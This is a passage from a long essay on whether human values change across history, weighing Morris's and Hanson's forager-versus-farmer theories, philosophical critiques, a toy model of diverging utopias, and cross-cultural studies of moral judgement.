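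Seaford also thinks that Morris flatters the present. Morris assumes that competition and efficiency, which modern capitalism prizes, drive every kind of cultural change. His slogan is "each age gets the thought it needs", and Seaford replies that Morris's arguments are "closer to the ideas of our ruling class" than to anything the present age requires. Morris dismisses ruling ideology as something academics have imagined and credits people with common sense, which he first defines as learning from experience. He later equates common sense with embracing markets and wage labour, and Pitetti reasonably objects that this is much narrower.

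Seaford has found a real gap in Morris's argument. A custom can survive because it helps a whole society to produce more, or because it helps a few people to keep what they have. Slavery plainly did the second, whether or not it also raised production. If peasants praised the king mainly because his men punished those who did not, their praise is poor evidence of what they valued. The charge of flattery is less fair, because Morris also expects further changes in energy use to soon make our most cherished values useless.

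Christine Korsgaard's objection to Morris's theory matters most for judging a utopia. Korsgaard (2015), in *Eternal Values, Evolving Values, and the Value of the Self*, distinguishes positive values, which people in a society actually hold, from real moral values, which they ought to hold. Morris's theory is about positive values. It might explain why farmers approved of slavery, but it could not show whether slavery was acceptable, even for farmers who had no other way to bring in the harvest.

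She also argues that positive values can work as Morris describes only if people think they are more than useful. A peasant who obeyed his lord purely because obedience was good for grain production would stop whenever nobody was looking. To keep obeying, he has to believe that the lord deserves his obedience. Morris's theory is therefore awkward to accept, because people who accept it would have to keep believing in equality while thinking that they believe in it only because it suits an economy that runs on oil.

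Korsgaard raises the possibility that people have some ability to recognise real moral values, and that social pressures can distort this ability. Foragers and modern people might then agree about political equality because both see something that farmers were under pressure to overlook. Morris is reluctant to say that farmers overlooked anything. He told Wiblin and Harris that nearly every society accepted slavery for 5,000 years, and asked, "Are they all wrong?" Korsgaard's distinction lets us answer that they were, but we would still want Morris to explain why they made the same mistake.

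One of Morris's stories shows how hard it is to tell when values have changed. As a graduate student he went to Kenya with a companion, both determined not to live like colonial anthropologists with servants. They could not look after themselves, so they hired local women to fetch their water and cook. Morris took this as proof that values adapt to the local economy. Pitetti replies that Kenya and England belong to the same world economy, in which Morris had always relied on the labour of poorer people, and that the only difference in Kenya was that he had to see them doing the work.

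The economists Stigler and Becker, who explain differences in behaviour by costs and skills, would have a third reading. Equality had become harder for Morris to practise, because it meant carrying his own water, so he practised it less. He may have valued it as much as before. To show that his values had changed, we would need to know what he thought of the arrangement and whether he would have kept the servants if the house had had a tap.

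### Descendants with alien values

Hanson extends the idea of changeable values to the future. He cites anthropologists' evidence that culture can make people want very different things. He argues that cultures changed greatly over the last 100,000 years, roughly as fast as technology and the economy did. He expects that within the next century or so, technology and the economy will change more than fifty times as fast as they do today. If culture keeps up, twenty years will bring as much cultural change as a thousand years would at today's speed. People now alive may then have to share the world with descendants whose values they find alien.

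Hanson made this argument in response to people who fear that AI systems will not share human values. He thinks our human descendants would not share them either, and complains that people who worry much more about AI cannot explain why. Tooby and Cosmides offer one explanation, which is that descendants who had not altered their brains would still inherit our mental mechanisms. Hanson also suspects that people would have voted against most past changes if they had understood what was coming. If so, a group's refusal to enter a utopia would be weak evidence that the utopia was bad, because people may refuse almost any distant future.

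The weakest step in the argument is the inference that values will become alien because they change fast. Hemlines change every year but show no long-term trend. Values could also change quickly in a familiar direction, and Hanson's other theory describes one.

### Bands that keep down the strong

That theory borrows from *Hierarchy in the Forest*, a 1999 book by the anthropologist Christopher Boehm that Hanson quotes in *Staying Like Foragers*. Boehm explains how foragers could be equal without assuming that they lacked ambition. In any band a few men will try to boss the others about. Each of the others may be too weak to resist alone, but together they can gossip about the bully, laugh at him, ignore his orders or move away. If nothing else works, they can kill him. Boehm calls this a reverse dominance hierarchy, because the ordinary members dominate the man who wants to dominate them.

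The coalition can never disband, because someone else will always try to dominate the group. Boehm thinks people maintained such coalitions very reliably as long as they lived in mobile bands, and that humans were basically egalitarian before 12,000 years ago. He says the trend for more than 5,000 years has been towards hierarchy, though people have reversed it in some places in the past few centuries.

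A reader commenting on Hanson's post asked how we know that everyone once lived in societies of equals. The question is fair, because some fishing societies of more recent times were ranked, and the remains of others may now lie under the sea. Boehm's mechanism is better supported than his dates. It could operate in some bands at any period, and it explains why people who want to dominate others might live for generations without masters.

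On this view, a woman from an egalitarian forager band would hate bullies but might not have any principle about equal rights, and she would see nothing odd in a whole camp turning on one man. In a utopia, she would probably want to know who could give orders and what the others did when that person became insufferable.

### Wealth and the return of forager ways

In *Forage vs Farm Future*, Hanson argues that 10,000 years gave people some time to adapt to farming, but much too little to adapt fully. In his theory, farmers had to do things that felt unnatural to people with foragers' instincts, such as staying put, working long hours, obeying superiors and keeping to one spouse. Their societies got them to do these things by raising the pressure to conform, with the help of religion, honour and politeness.

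Much of that pressure relied on fear. A farmer who angered his neighbours or his god might lose the help that kept his children from starving, so he heeded both. Industry then made people rich, and a person with savings, a doctor and a police force has less to fear from disapproval. As social pressure weakens, people drift towards whatever feels natural, which Hanson thinks is mostly what foragers did. He first noticed the pattern in surveys comparing rich and poor countries. He says its signs include more leisure, travel and artistic variety, looser sexual rules, and a dislike of slavery and rank.

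Hanson thinks politics has changed in the same direction. A forager band would gossip about a problem until its members agreed, and then act together. He thinks educated people around the world now do something similar on a huge scale, talking until they reach a consensus that governments feel bound to follow. Most farmers, by contrast, saw themselves as members of small groups under distant rulers they could not persuade.

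Hanson makes a large exception for work. People accept ranking at school and orders from a boss, which foragers would have found humiliating, because these habits produce the wealth that lets them live more like foragers in their free time. The exception is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because any modern custom that resembles forager life can be explained by wealth and any other custom by the needs of industry. To make the theory testable, Hanson would have to say in advance which customs industry needs.

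Violence is harder to explain as a return to forager attitudes. Hanson expects such a return to bring less war and less cruelty, but one reader objected that violence was much worse in the past, so a real return ought to bring more of it. Morris's figures support the reader. They show violence declining through both the farming and industrial periods, and a return to earlier values can't explain a trend that never reversed. Morris also says that modern people go further than foragers towards equality between the sexes. Wealth may have brought back some forager attitudes, while governments, contraception and machines produced others that no forager had.

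Hanson's theory is closer than Morris's to the view that human values are stable. If farmers always had foragers' inclinations and acted against them under pressure, then the inclinations survived and only the consequences of following them changed. But many farmers also taught their children that obedience was right and felt ashamed of their own disobedience. If values are what people use to judge lives and societies, then obedience was one of their values. Hanson himself thinks culture can reshape people a great deal, so he has to claim both that pressure can push people a long way from forager ways and that they tend to go back when it eases.

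### Three language models judge six centuries

In May 2026 Hanson tested the theory by asking three large language models to find 100 cultural changes in the West for each of four periods. The models then scored every change as a move towards forager ways, a move towards farmer ways, or neither. *Staying Like Foragers* reports the results as averages over the models, leaving out the changes that fitted neither label:

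| Period | Share of classifiable changes towards forager ways |
|---|---|
| 1400–1726 | 37% |
| 1726–1826 | 59% |
| 1826–1926 | 65% |
| 1926–2026 | 89% |

Hanson concludes that the theory explains a lot about the last century. He sees a real but weaker tendency in the two centuries before it, and the opposite tendency in the earliest period.

Suppose a model could classify 60 of its 100 changes. A share of 89% would then mean about 53 changes towards forager ways and 7 towards farmer ways, which is very unlikely to be luck. A share of 59% would mean about 35 against 25, and 60 coin tosses give at least 35 heads about one time in ten. Using three models adds less support than three independent tests would, because the models learned from much the same texts and probably listed many of the same events.

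The bigger difficulty is that models trained on modern writing both chose the changes and scored them. Modern authors have written far more about votes for women and the end of empires than about the spread of exams, passports and performance reviews, so a model that lists what authors find important will tend to list the first kind. The models also learned about foragers from modern authors, many of whom describe foragers as free, equal and playful because they admire those qualities. Hanson has been writing about foragers and farmers since 2010, so some of the training texts may have been his own posts.

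The 37% shows that the models did not label everything as forager-like. But the same pattern would come from a familiar story of Western history, in which kings and churches tighten their control in the early modern period, the Enlightenment loosens it, and nearly everyone becomes free in the 20th century. The test shows that Hanson's two categories fit this story well, and increasingly well towards the present. This is informative because a theory about the direction of history could easily have failed to fit it.

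It does not show that wealth caused the changes. Incomes rose enormously between 1826 and 1926, yet the share was only six points higher than in the century before. Hanson adds other causes to explain the last hundred years. He suggests that trade and travel made people feel part of much larger communities, that schooling taught elites to think in abstractions, and that schools brought young people together and so created youth cultures that changed values quickly. These suggestions are sensible, but he could have made different ones if the numbers had been different.

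The test also cannot distinguish Hanson's view from Morris's. Morris thinks that foragers and fossil-fuel users both dislike political hierarchy, so he too would expect many recent changes to look forager-like. Historians who had never heard of either theory could draw up the lists from diaries and court records, and other people could score them without seeing the dates. The lists could also cover countries such as Japan and South Korea, which grew rich later than Britain. If wealth brings back forager ways, the shift should come later there.

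Rich people in farming societies would be an even better test. Hanson thinks they often drifted towards forager ways because they were safe enough to ignore the rules that bound their tenants. If Morris's theory is right, they should have held farming values as firmly as anyone, since their wealth depended on farming and on other people's obedience.

### The visitor and the ploughman

If Morris is right, the woman from 20,000 years ago would not feel at home in a modern utopia. She and her hosts would both dislike kings, but for different reasons, and their societies would have developed that dislike independently. They would soon disagree about other things. If a neighbour had three houses, she might nag him until he gave one away, which her hosts would call harassment. If a man kept humiliating people, her camp might have killed him and been proud of it, which would horrify her hosts.

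On this theory, the utopia would reward a hunter-gatherer for adopting new habits, and after some years she might sincerely approve of them. Her approval would then be weaker evidence that the utopia was good, because people in slave societies also came to approve of slavery. The designers' own values might also be out of date by the time the utopia was built, and its inhabitants might need different ones. Morris told Wiblin and Harris that the next hundred years could change human life more than the last hundred thousand did, if development continues at its 20th-century pace.

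A ploughman from the year 1300 who arrived on the same day would have a practical advantage, because he would know about money, bread, law courts and towns full of strangers, none of which the hunter-gatherer has ever seen. But he would keep asking who the lord is, and it would shock him that daughters choose their own lovers, that children answer back, and that nobody seems afraid of God. Hanson would expect her to feel more at home than him among people who spend their days talking, dancing and making fun of anyone who acts superior.

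She should also like the utopia better than today's rich countries. If people put up with bosses and exams only because industry needs them, a society whose machines did the work could drop both. In *Forage vs Farm Future*, Hanson imagines an extreme version in which people live as foragers again, wandering in bands through virtual forests maintained by robots, without predators, famines or plagues.

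He doubts that it would last. As long as societies or individuals compete, he sees no reason why forager ways should win, and he thinks the farmers' methods of getting people to do unnatural things would be more useful in strange new conditions. For example, in a future of ems, which are computer copies of human brains, religious ems might more readily accept being deleted when a better version came along. His 2026 post describes a nearer danger. He expects our civilisation to decline, partly because people with forager attitudes regulate too much and change their values without asking whether the new ones will help them survive. He thinks descendants of groups like the Amish and the ultra-Orthodox Haredim may replace it, which would create a world easier for a farmer to live in than for a forager.

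## When two peoples count as having the same values

Writers who disagree about whether values are stable are partly disagreeing about how to describe the same facts. Hume and Morris could visit the same village of slave-owning farmers and agree on every detail of its life. Hume would notice the villagers' ambition, vanity and friendships and conclude that they were much like his neighbours in Edinburgh, while Morris would notice their approval of slavery and conclude that their values were different from ours.

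### One practice at four levels

Many societies have had a custom of killing newborn twins. In the economists Fenske and Wang's data on 23 African countries, roughly a quarter of births come from ethnic groups that once had this custom. By contrast, people in Igbo-Ora, a town in south-west Nigeria, cook bean pottage to celebrate twins, and some treat them as gods, according to *Community perceptions on causes of high dizygotic twinning rate in Igbo-Ora*.

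Suppose a mother in a mobile band has twins in a bad year. She has enough milk for one baby, so she keeps the first and kills the second. We can describe the value behind her choice in more or less general terms:

| Description of the value | Who would agree with it | What it predicts about the second twin |
|---|---|---|
| When twins arrive, kill the second | Her band and others with the same rule | She will kill it |
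| Do not rear a baby who would endanger another child | Many people with little food and no other source of milk | She will kill it if she can feed only one |
| Give one's children the best chance of surviving | Most people anywhere | It depends on food, help and medicine |
| Care for one's family | Almost everyone | Very little |

More people agree with each description than with the one above it, but each is less useful for predicting what the mother will do. Someone from Igbo-Ora would find the first description appalling and the last obvious. The specific rule affected whether children lived. *A gene–culture co-evolutionary perspective on the puzzle of human twinship* reports that more twins died young in African societies that allowed the killing of twins than in those that did not.

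A general description can cover more kinds of cases, though. In Quillette's *Burying a Child* (2018), Kuchingi, a man from the Ache hunter-gatherers of Paraguay, recalls that his mother killed his newborn brother because Kuchingi was still small. Someone had told her she would not have enough milk and "must feed the older one". The brother was not a twin, so a rule about twins would not have predicted his death, but the second description in the table would have.

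The second description also implies that mothers will keep both twins once they can feed them. Fenske and Wang find that twins are now no more likely to die in groups that used to kill them than in other groups. Perhaps parents always wanted to save as many children as they could, and it became easier. But Fenske and Wang treat the change as a rapid shift in social norms, and we cannot tell from the death rates alone how much the parents' deeper values changed.

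We also cannot be sure that the table describes the right value. Anthropologists have explained the killing of twins by shortage, but also in at least three other ways. Some people thought twins proved that the mother had committed adultery or another great sin, and killed them as the penalty. Some may have wanted to show that humans, unlike animals, do not have litters. For others, two children from one birth had no proper place in the kinship system. *Comparative constitution of twinship* (2000) calls infanticide the most extreme of the "normalising" strategies societies use when twins are born.

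Each of these explanations would give us a different table. We could generalize a penalty for adultery to "protect marriage", and a horror of litters to "respect what makes us human". Many modern people would agree with those values too. Since we can generalize almost any custom to a value that everyone likes, finding such a value is poor evidence that we have understood the custom.

The mother's value may not even be the one that matters. *Infanticide and Human Self Domestication* argues that parents did not make these decisions in private. Men as well as women attended Ache births, and the elders of a band that shared its meat had their own reasons to limit the number of people to feed. If the elders decided, "care for one's family" might better describe how the mother consoled herself than why the baby died.

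Travellers' reports have the opposite bias. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah points out that an ethnographer who had been away for a year or two needed something new to report, and "they are pretty much like us" was not enough. Yet it had to be broadly true, since the strangers had jokes, gods and children's stories, and wept. The written record therefore probably makes other peoples look stranger than they would seem to a neighbour.

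### What a shared value has to rule out

A claim that two peoples share a value is informative only if it rules out some choice. "Both peoples care for their families" rules out parents abandoning a healthy child in a good year for no reason, but it allows killing a twin, marrying off a daughter against her will and sending a son to war, all of which people have done for their families' sake. "Both peoples would save an older child before a newborn" rules out much more, and we could find out that it was false.

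Claims that two peoples' values differ should pass the same test. If the mother in the band does not value the lives of infants, we would not expect her to grieve for the baby or ask whether her sister could nurse it. We also learn little from Stigler and Becker's proposal that everyone has the same tastes until somebody lists the basic goods in advance.

How specifically we need to describe people's values depends on the choices they will face. The designers of a utopia's maternity ward don't need to settle the dispute about twins, because a mother who would kill her second twin in a shortage can keep both if there is enough milk and medicine. But she might have to decide whether to choose her children's sex before birth, and whether to let a machine raise them. "Give one's children the best chance of surviving" doesn't help her make either choice, because her children will survive whatever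 she decides.

### The villagers who killed a witch

People who share a value sometimes act differently because they have different beliefs about the facts. Suppose four children die in a village within a month, and the villagers kill an old widow because they think she bewitched the children. A visitor from Toronto is horrified, but if a neighbour at home had poisoned four children, he would want the police to stop her and a court to punish her. The villagers are wrong that the widow killed the children, but he shares their view that people who kill children should be stopped and punished, even if he would choose a milder punishment.

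We could test this explanation by changing the belief. Suppose a nurse shows the villagers that cholera in the well killed the children. If they clean the well and stop accusing widows, the visitor was right that they mainly disagreed with him about facts. If they believe her but still want to drive out the next widow, the belief explained less than he thought.

Correcting a belief can also reveal a deeper disagreement. People who kill twins because they see them as proof of adultery would lose that reason if they learned how twins form. But they might still think it acceptable to kill a child for its mother's adultery, and most modern people would find that harder to forgive than a mistake about biology.

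People's beliefs can't be separated from their values when they learned the two together. A girl growing up in a village that believes in witches hears that a witch is a woman who eats alone, picks quarrels and envies other people's babies, and she learns to fear and despise such women from the same stories. When a widow refuses to share her porridge, the girl counts it as evidence that the widow is a witch. If the girl stopped believing in witches, she might also stop despising women who eat alone, or she might find a new reason to despise them. It is hard to say which outcome would leave her values unchanged.

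People can also have motives for their beliefs. A man who accuses the widow may want her field, or want his neighbours to see how loyal he is. He is not simply mistaken, so better evidence may not change his mind.

Kind customs can also depend on false beliefs, so it would be unfair to blame such beliefs for every cruel custom and assume that the kind ones show what people really value. In Igbo-Ora, some people say that kindness to twins, and gifts to their parents, will bring more twins. If they stopped believing this, they might be less kind. This is a problem for anyone who relies on extrapolated values, because removing false beliefs could remove some good values as well.

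### What people want once they have enough

David Manheim argues in *Values Weren't Complex Once* that abundance gives people more to disagree about. In his account, early humans had three basic desires, for food, fighting and sex. Food was scarce, so getting enough mattered more than the exact flavour. Keeping relatives and babies alive was hard, so people had less occasion to argue about the value of a dog's life compared with an old man's. Once people have met their basic aims, they keep trying to improve things but have no clear direction, and Manheim thinks noise largely determines what they value next.

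Another commenter brought up an imaginary robot that shoots at anything blue. The robot seems to want to rid the world of blue, just as early humans seemed to want to spread their genes. The commenter thought humans differ from the robot because they understand the world much better and make plans, and that the motives behind those plans have not changed very much since people were hunter-gatherers. "We know, we've talked to them," the commenter wrote, adding that hunter-gatherers still like happiness, meaning and validation.

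Manheim replied that he was asking what determines which things people plan to do. He wrote that if the robot has already destroyed everything blue, "the next priority is very underspecified".

The commenter's claim does rule out a hunter-gatherer who would be content with a warm room and good food when nobody cared whether she lived. But anthropologists have not talked to hunter-gatherers whose needs were permanently met, which is the situation Manheim's argument is about. In that situation, one person might find meaning in prayer and another in breeding orchids, and each might think the other was wasting her life.

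However, Manheim oversimplifies the past. Poor societies already disagreed about whether to kill twins or worship them, and hunger did not make them agree. Scarcity may limit how far people can act on their values without making those values simple.

Another commenter thought that, beyond basic needs, people mostly want status, and that this desire is as universal as hunger. Manheim answered that chance and history determine what brings status, whether that is tennis, the video game Dota or being cited by other researchers. The commenter didn't see why this made values complex, since people might have one simple value and pursue it wherever they could. They were again disagreeing about the level of description, because a desire for status describes everyone but doesn't predict who will take up tennis.

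The commenter also cited an older post in which Phil Goetz claims that human values already differ as much as values can. Goetz contrasts a man who loves old cars for their beauty with someone who wants the longest yacht in the harbour. A rich society could give every car lover a beautiful car, but it could not give everyone the longest yacht. He compares the two kinds of value to two sums. The sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … never passes 1, while 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit, though they start out much the same.

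Goetz is right that this difference matters greatly to anyone trying to satisfy everybody, the task he imagines giving to an AI. But he admits that humans cover only a tiny part of the space of possible values, so they differ "as much as values can" only in this one respect. He also drew the distinction from the memoirs of Hollywood celebrities, who are not a representative sample of humanity. And if every society contains people of both kinds, his argument gives no reason to think that hunter-gatherers differ from modern people.

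Another of Manheim's readers pointed out that different values need not lead to conflict. Two people who like different foods, for example, can each eat what they like. Manheim replied that some small moral differences have huge consequences. Suppose one person thinks a hen matters a thousandth as much as a human, and another thinks it doesn't matter at all. They could be friends for years without finding out, but they would disagree about a farm with a million hens, which to the first person matters as much as a thousand people.

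### Why a utopia makes small differences larger

Scott Alexander's *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018) explains how such differences can stay hidden. People with a strong grip usually have strong arms, but the person with the strongest grip rarely has the strongest arms. A boxer is stronger than an 80-year-old woman by either measure, but which of two champions is stronger may depend on the measure we use.

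The word "happy" also has several possible meanings. When researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Scandinavian countries come out on top. When they ask about positive emotion, Latin American countries do, and when they ask how meaningful life is, African countries do. But everyone agrees that a millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in constant pain. A child who learns the word from such examples could be learning any of these meanings, and nobody will notice which until she has to compare countries like Finland and Costa Rica, where the answer depends on the meaning.

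Alexander thinks people learn morality in much the same way. They judge a moral system partly by whether it gets familiar cases right, so different systems agree on those cases, just as his train lines share a track at first. Where the systems diverge, he imagines utilitarians filling the universe with rats on heroin, and religious people spending all their time singing praises inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

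Alexander then doubts the comparison with strength. The person with the strongest grip still has good arms, but a religious person would see a universe of drugged rats as an abomination, not a second choice. Alexander also finds the conflict within himself. He feels morally bound to follow all the familiar principles at once, which is easy while they agree. But an extreme world that satisfied one principle perfectly and violated another would repel him, whichever one it satisfied.

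So if a hunter-gatherer recoiled from a utopia, we could not conclude that her values differed from the designers', because the designers might recoil from it too once they saw it built. Alexander says this is a problem only for people like him, who think morality depends on our ideas of it. Someone who believes in independent moral facts can do what is right, though she would still have to find out what that is.

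In ordinary life nobody has enough power to pursue one value to its limit. The woman from 20,000 years ago and the designers could probably agree on which of two winters was better, because the better one would have more food, fewer deaths and fewer quarrels. But in a utopia, the designers have to decide what there should be most of.

### Two groups and two goods

A small model shows how much this can matter. Suppose that people care about only two goods, the company of their relatives (x) and new things to learn and do (y). Group A cares somewhat more about relatives, and group B somewhat more about novelty:

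V_A = 0.6x + 0.4y

V_B = 0.4x + 0.6y

In ordinary life, how much of each good a person gets depends on luck. Suppose the amounts, x and y, vary independently, each with a variance of 1. The covariance between the two groups' scores is then 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. The variance of each group's scores is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, so the correlation is 0.48 ÷ 0.52, or about 0.92. If both amounts follow a bell curve, the groups will disagree about which of two random lives is better only about one time in eight. An anthropologist who visited both groups would probably report that they had the same values.

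Suppose each group designs a world by dividing a fixed stock of resources so that x + y = 1. If value is linear, an extra hour with relatives is worth as much after a thousand hours as after one, so group A should spend everything on relatives. That world scores 0.6 for group A but only 0.4 for group B, which could have scored 0.6 in a world of pure novelty. Each group's best world gives the other group two thirds of its highest possible score.

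Suppose instead that value grows with the square root of each good, so that people need four times as much of something to get twice the value from it:

V_A = 0.6√x + 0.4√y

V_B = 0.4√x + 0.6√y

Group A's best world now has some of both goods, in the ratio 0.6² to 0.4², or about 69% relatives and 31% novelty. Here are the results for both versions:

| How value grows | Group A's best world | Value to A | Value to B | Share of B's own best |
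|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | all x | 0.60 | 0.40 | 67% |
| Square root | 69% x, 31% y | 0.72 | 0.67 | 92% |

The weights are the same in both versions, so only the shape of the value function has changed. We therefore cannot work out how far apart people's utopias would be just by asking them to rank their values, as psychologists like Schwartz do. We would also need to know how quickly they get enough of each thing.

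People clearly get enough of some things, such as food, but it is less clear that they ever get enough status. A classical utilitarian will never think there is enough happiness. Carlsmith warns against assuming that people's selfish wants level off and leave room for more generous ones just because that would be convenient, since someone would have to show that they do.

Differences in values can also matter more than in either version. If group B needs at least a little of both goods for life to be worth anything, a world with relatives and no novelty at all is worth nothing to it. Yudkowsky holds a similar view about boredom. He thinks a future that repeated one perfect experience forever would be worthless. Carlsmith replies that some of his friends would be fine with such a future.

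A world that falls far short of a group's ideal may still be a great improvement on its old one. Suppose the utopia has ten times the resources of the old world, so that x + y = 10, and value is linear. Group A's favourite world then scores 4 for group B, while the best life available to group B in the old world scored 0.6. Group B's members might gladly move in, yet never stop objecting to its design. But the model only covers goods that people are willing to trade for one another. Someone who thinks it unforgivable to leave the dead unburied would not accept ten times as much of everything else in exchange.

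## What studies of living hunter-gatherers and other small-scale societies show

Researchers have looked for shared values by searching ethnographies for examples of praise and blame, by asking people to judge stories about thieves and poisoned wells, and by running experiments in which they offered people biscuits. Some of the people they studied are hunter-gatherers. Many others farm, herd or fish in small-scale societies, where states and markets control little of daily life. Psychologists usually test university students, who live more like the designers of a utopia than nearly all of these people do.

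### Behaviour that people praise everywhere

In 1991 the anthropologist Donald Brown published a list of features that he thought every human society shares. The moral ones include returning favours, generosity, hospitality, sexual modesty and some idea of property. Brown did not supply the data needed to check the list, so it is best to treat its entries as informed guesses.

The Oxford researcher Oliver Scott Curry started instead from the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. Suppose two men want the same fig tree. If they fight, both may get hurt. They do better if the weaker man gives way, if they split the figs, or if both accept that the tree belongs to whoever found it first. Curry therefore expects people everywhere to approve of deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting property. By similar reasoning, he expects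 them to approve of helping one's family, standing by one's group, returning favours and being brave.

Curry and two colleagues tested this on 60 societies from the Human Relations Area Files, a large archive of ethnographies. They read 3,460 paragraphs about right and wrong. In 962 cases a paragraph showed whether people thought one of the seven kinds of behaviour was good or bad, and in 961 they thought it was good. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where people could admire a man for stealing openly because it showed that he wasn't afraid of anyone. The researchers found approval of respect for property in 90% of the societies, of helping family in 78%, of bravery in 53% and of fair division in 15%.

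The method made the theory hard to disprove. The coders counted a bare mention of "property rights" as approval. They also had nothing to count when an ethnographer left a subject out, and ethnographers seldom record that a people has no opinion about bravery. *Gods are watching and so what?*, a study of religion in 15 cultures, lists such gaps among the biases of research that relies on coded ethnographies. In Curry's sample, societies with more text in the archive tended to show more of the seven values. The low figure for fair division may partly reflect what ethnographers chose to write about. It is also low partly because the coders accepted only cases in which dividing something settled or prevented a dispute.

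Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, used a computer to extend the search to 256 societies. They compiled a list of words for each value, such as "clan" for family and "gallant" for bravery, and measured how often those words occurred in 9,653 paragraphs about ethics. How a society fed itself accounted for at most about 2% of the variation in any of the seven values.

Word counts offer weak evidence against Ian Morris's view that farmers learned to admire obedience and foragers did not. Words for deference made up 0.18% of the text about hunter-gatherers and 0.21% of the text about intensive farmers. They were most common, at 0.34%, in the text about commercial economies, where Morris would expect people to have turned against hierarchy. The evidence is weak because the counts include words for deference even in passages about people who reject it, such as a band that laughs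 at anyone who demands fealty.

Alfano and colleagues compared the computer's results with those of the earlier human readers, and the two often disagreed. The computer classified 579 paragraphs as about family values, but the readers had chosen only 110 of those. It also predicted fair division in 58% of the original 60 societies, while the readers had found it in 15%. The larger study therefore covers many more peoples, but its method is much less reliable.

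When the researchers read some of the paragraphs themselves, they found apparent exceptions. Pashtun parents encouraged children to steal from other houses and admired a daring theft as a sign of courage. An ethnographer of the !Kung wrote that they "attach no value to fighting" and that their heroes are healers. Alfano and colleagues think one moral value competes with another in such cases. This is a reasonable explanation of the Pashtun thefts, since people there evidently valued bravery as well as property. It is less convincing for the !Kung, unless we count a healer's work as a form of bravery.

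Even if people everywhere praise all seven kinds of behaviour, they may not rank them alike. Seven values can be ranked in 5,040 ways, and a society with any of those rankings could have produced the same findings. Curry and his colleagues could not measure ranking, though they had the impression that family came before the group in some societies and after it in others. In one ethnography of Montenegro, people badly wanted a feud between clans to end, but they also deeply respected a clan that kept seeking revenge. People elsewhere might praise both peace and honour and still tell the clan to stop. A hunter-gatherer and her hosts in a utopia could likewise agree that family loyalty and respect for property are good, but disagree about whether she should report her brother for stealing.

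### Accidents and intentions

Most people in rich countries think it is worse to poison a well on purpose than by accident. *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* (Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people elsewhere agree. The researchers told stories to 322 people in ten societies, including Hadza hunter-gatherers, Himba herders in Namibia, villagers on the Fijian island of Yasawa and residents of Los Angeles. In the stories someone hit another person, took a bag that wasn't his, poisoned a village well or ate a forbidden food. In some versions he clearly meant to do it or had a motive, and in others it was an accident or he had a good reason not to do it. The listeners judged how bad the act was, whether he deserved punishment and what other people would think of him.

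Across all ten societies, the odds of people judging an act one step more harshly, on a five-point scale, were about five times higher if the act was intentional. Intent mattered most for theft, where it multiplied the odds by 20, and least for the forbidden food, where it multiplied them by 1.5. The effect also varied greatly between societies, and was largest in the two Western communities, Los Angeles and rural Storozhnitsa. It was not significant overall on Yasawa or among the Himba, and the Hadza made little or no distinction between intentional and unintentional acts in some of the stories that other people took most seriously.

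In a second set of stories, a man hit someone but had a possible excuse. People in all ten societies were much more lenient if he was defending himself, or if he needed to get past the other man to reach a bucket and put out a fire. Insanity and honest mistakes were good excuses in Los Angeles but not on Yasawa. No society excused a man for hitting a weaker person in the sincere belief that it would toughen the victim up. If this holds more generally, a hunter-gatherer and her hosts in a utopia would not forgive each other's customs just because the other side believed in them.

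The anthropologist Dan Sperber criticised the study in *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*, published by Cognition and Culture. He doubted that "bad person" and "punishment" mean similar enough things across cultures to make the numbers comparable. The Yasawans had given much the same mild rating to everything in the first set of stories, and he suspected that they thought pointing to the middle of the scale was the proper way to answer. The theft in the story also involved strangers, while on Yasawa nearly everyone knows everyone else. Clark Barrett, who led the research, replied that differences in how people understood the stories might explain some, much or even all of the variation.

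Sperber's suspicion about the scale cannot be the whole explanation, because the same islanders gave different answers when the man had acted in self-defence. But the samples were small. About 32 people took part in each society, and each person heard four stories from the first set. On average, only about 16 people in each place judged a well-poisoning in which the man had meant harm or had a motive, and about 16 judged one in which he had not.

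Barrett later took a milder view of the differences. In *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, Barrett and Saxe (2021) argue that people in every known society consider intentions in some situations and not in others. Where water is scarce, putting anything in a shared well may seem so reckless that meaning no harm doesn't excuse it. Americans also sometimes disregard intentions, as when a driver speeds without noticing or a company's truck injures a cyclist.

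In Madagascar, people treat intent as relevant to some wrongs but not others. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, found that people there expect incest to bring disaster on the whole community even if the couple didn't know they were related. But Barrett and Saxe report that the same people will accept an apology and repayment from a neighbour who breaks a bucket by accident, and take him before the village assembly if he did it on purpose. A researcher who asked only about incest would therefore have misunderstood Malagasy morality.

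Societies still differ in ways that could matter a great deal to someone who moved between them. One search of ethnographies found records on the role of intent in 38 societies. In 16 of them, people demanded the same punishment or compensation for some harms, usually a death, whether or not anyone had intended the harm. If a machine in the utopia accidentally killed the son of a visitor from one of these societies, and her hosts offered sympathy but no compensation, she might conclude that they did not take his death seriously.

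People in at least some small-scale societies consider consequences as well as rules when making moral judgments. *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports that small farmers in Nicaragua readily accepted sacrificing one person to save several from a runaway trolley in the thought experiments known as trolley problems.

*Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, which covers five small-scale societies and two large ones, found that people tend to condemn a wrong less severely if it took place far away or long ago, or if local authorities approved of it. A hunter-gatherer who had only heard about a utopia might therefore object to its customs less than she would after moving there. Her consent to the move would then be a poor guide to whether she would approve of the place once she lived in it.

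### Sharing money and judging neighbours

In the ultimatum game, one player receives a sum of money and offers part of it to another. If the second player accepts, they divide the money as proposed. If she refuses, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept even a tiny offer, but people often refuse offers they consider insulting.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran this game in 15 small-scale societies and published a full account in 2005. Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the money to more than half. Offers tended to be higher in societies where people bought and sold more, and where making a living required more cooperation outside the family. This is some evidence against the idea that markets simply make people selfish. But the societies also differed in religion, language and village size, among other things, so it is hard to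 tell how much of the difference in offers was due to markets.

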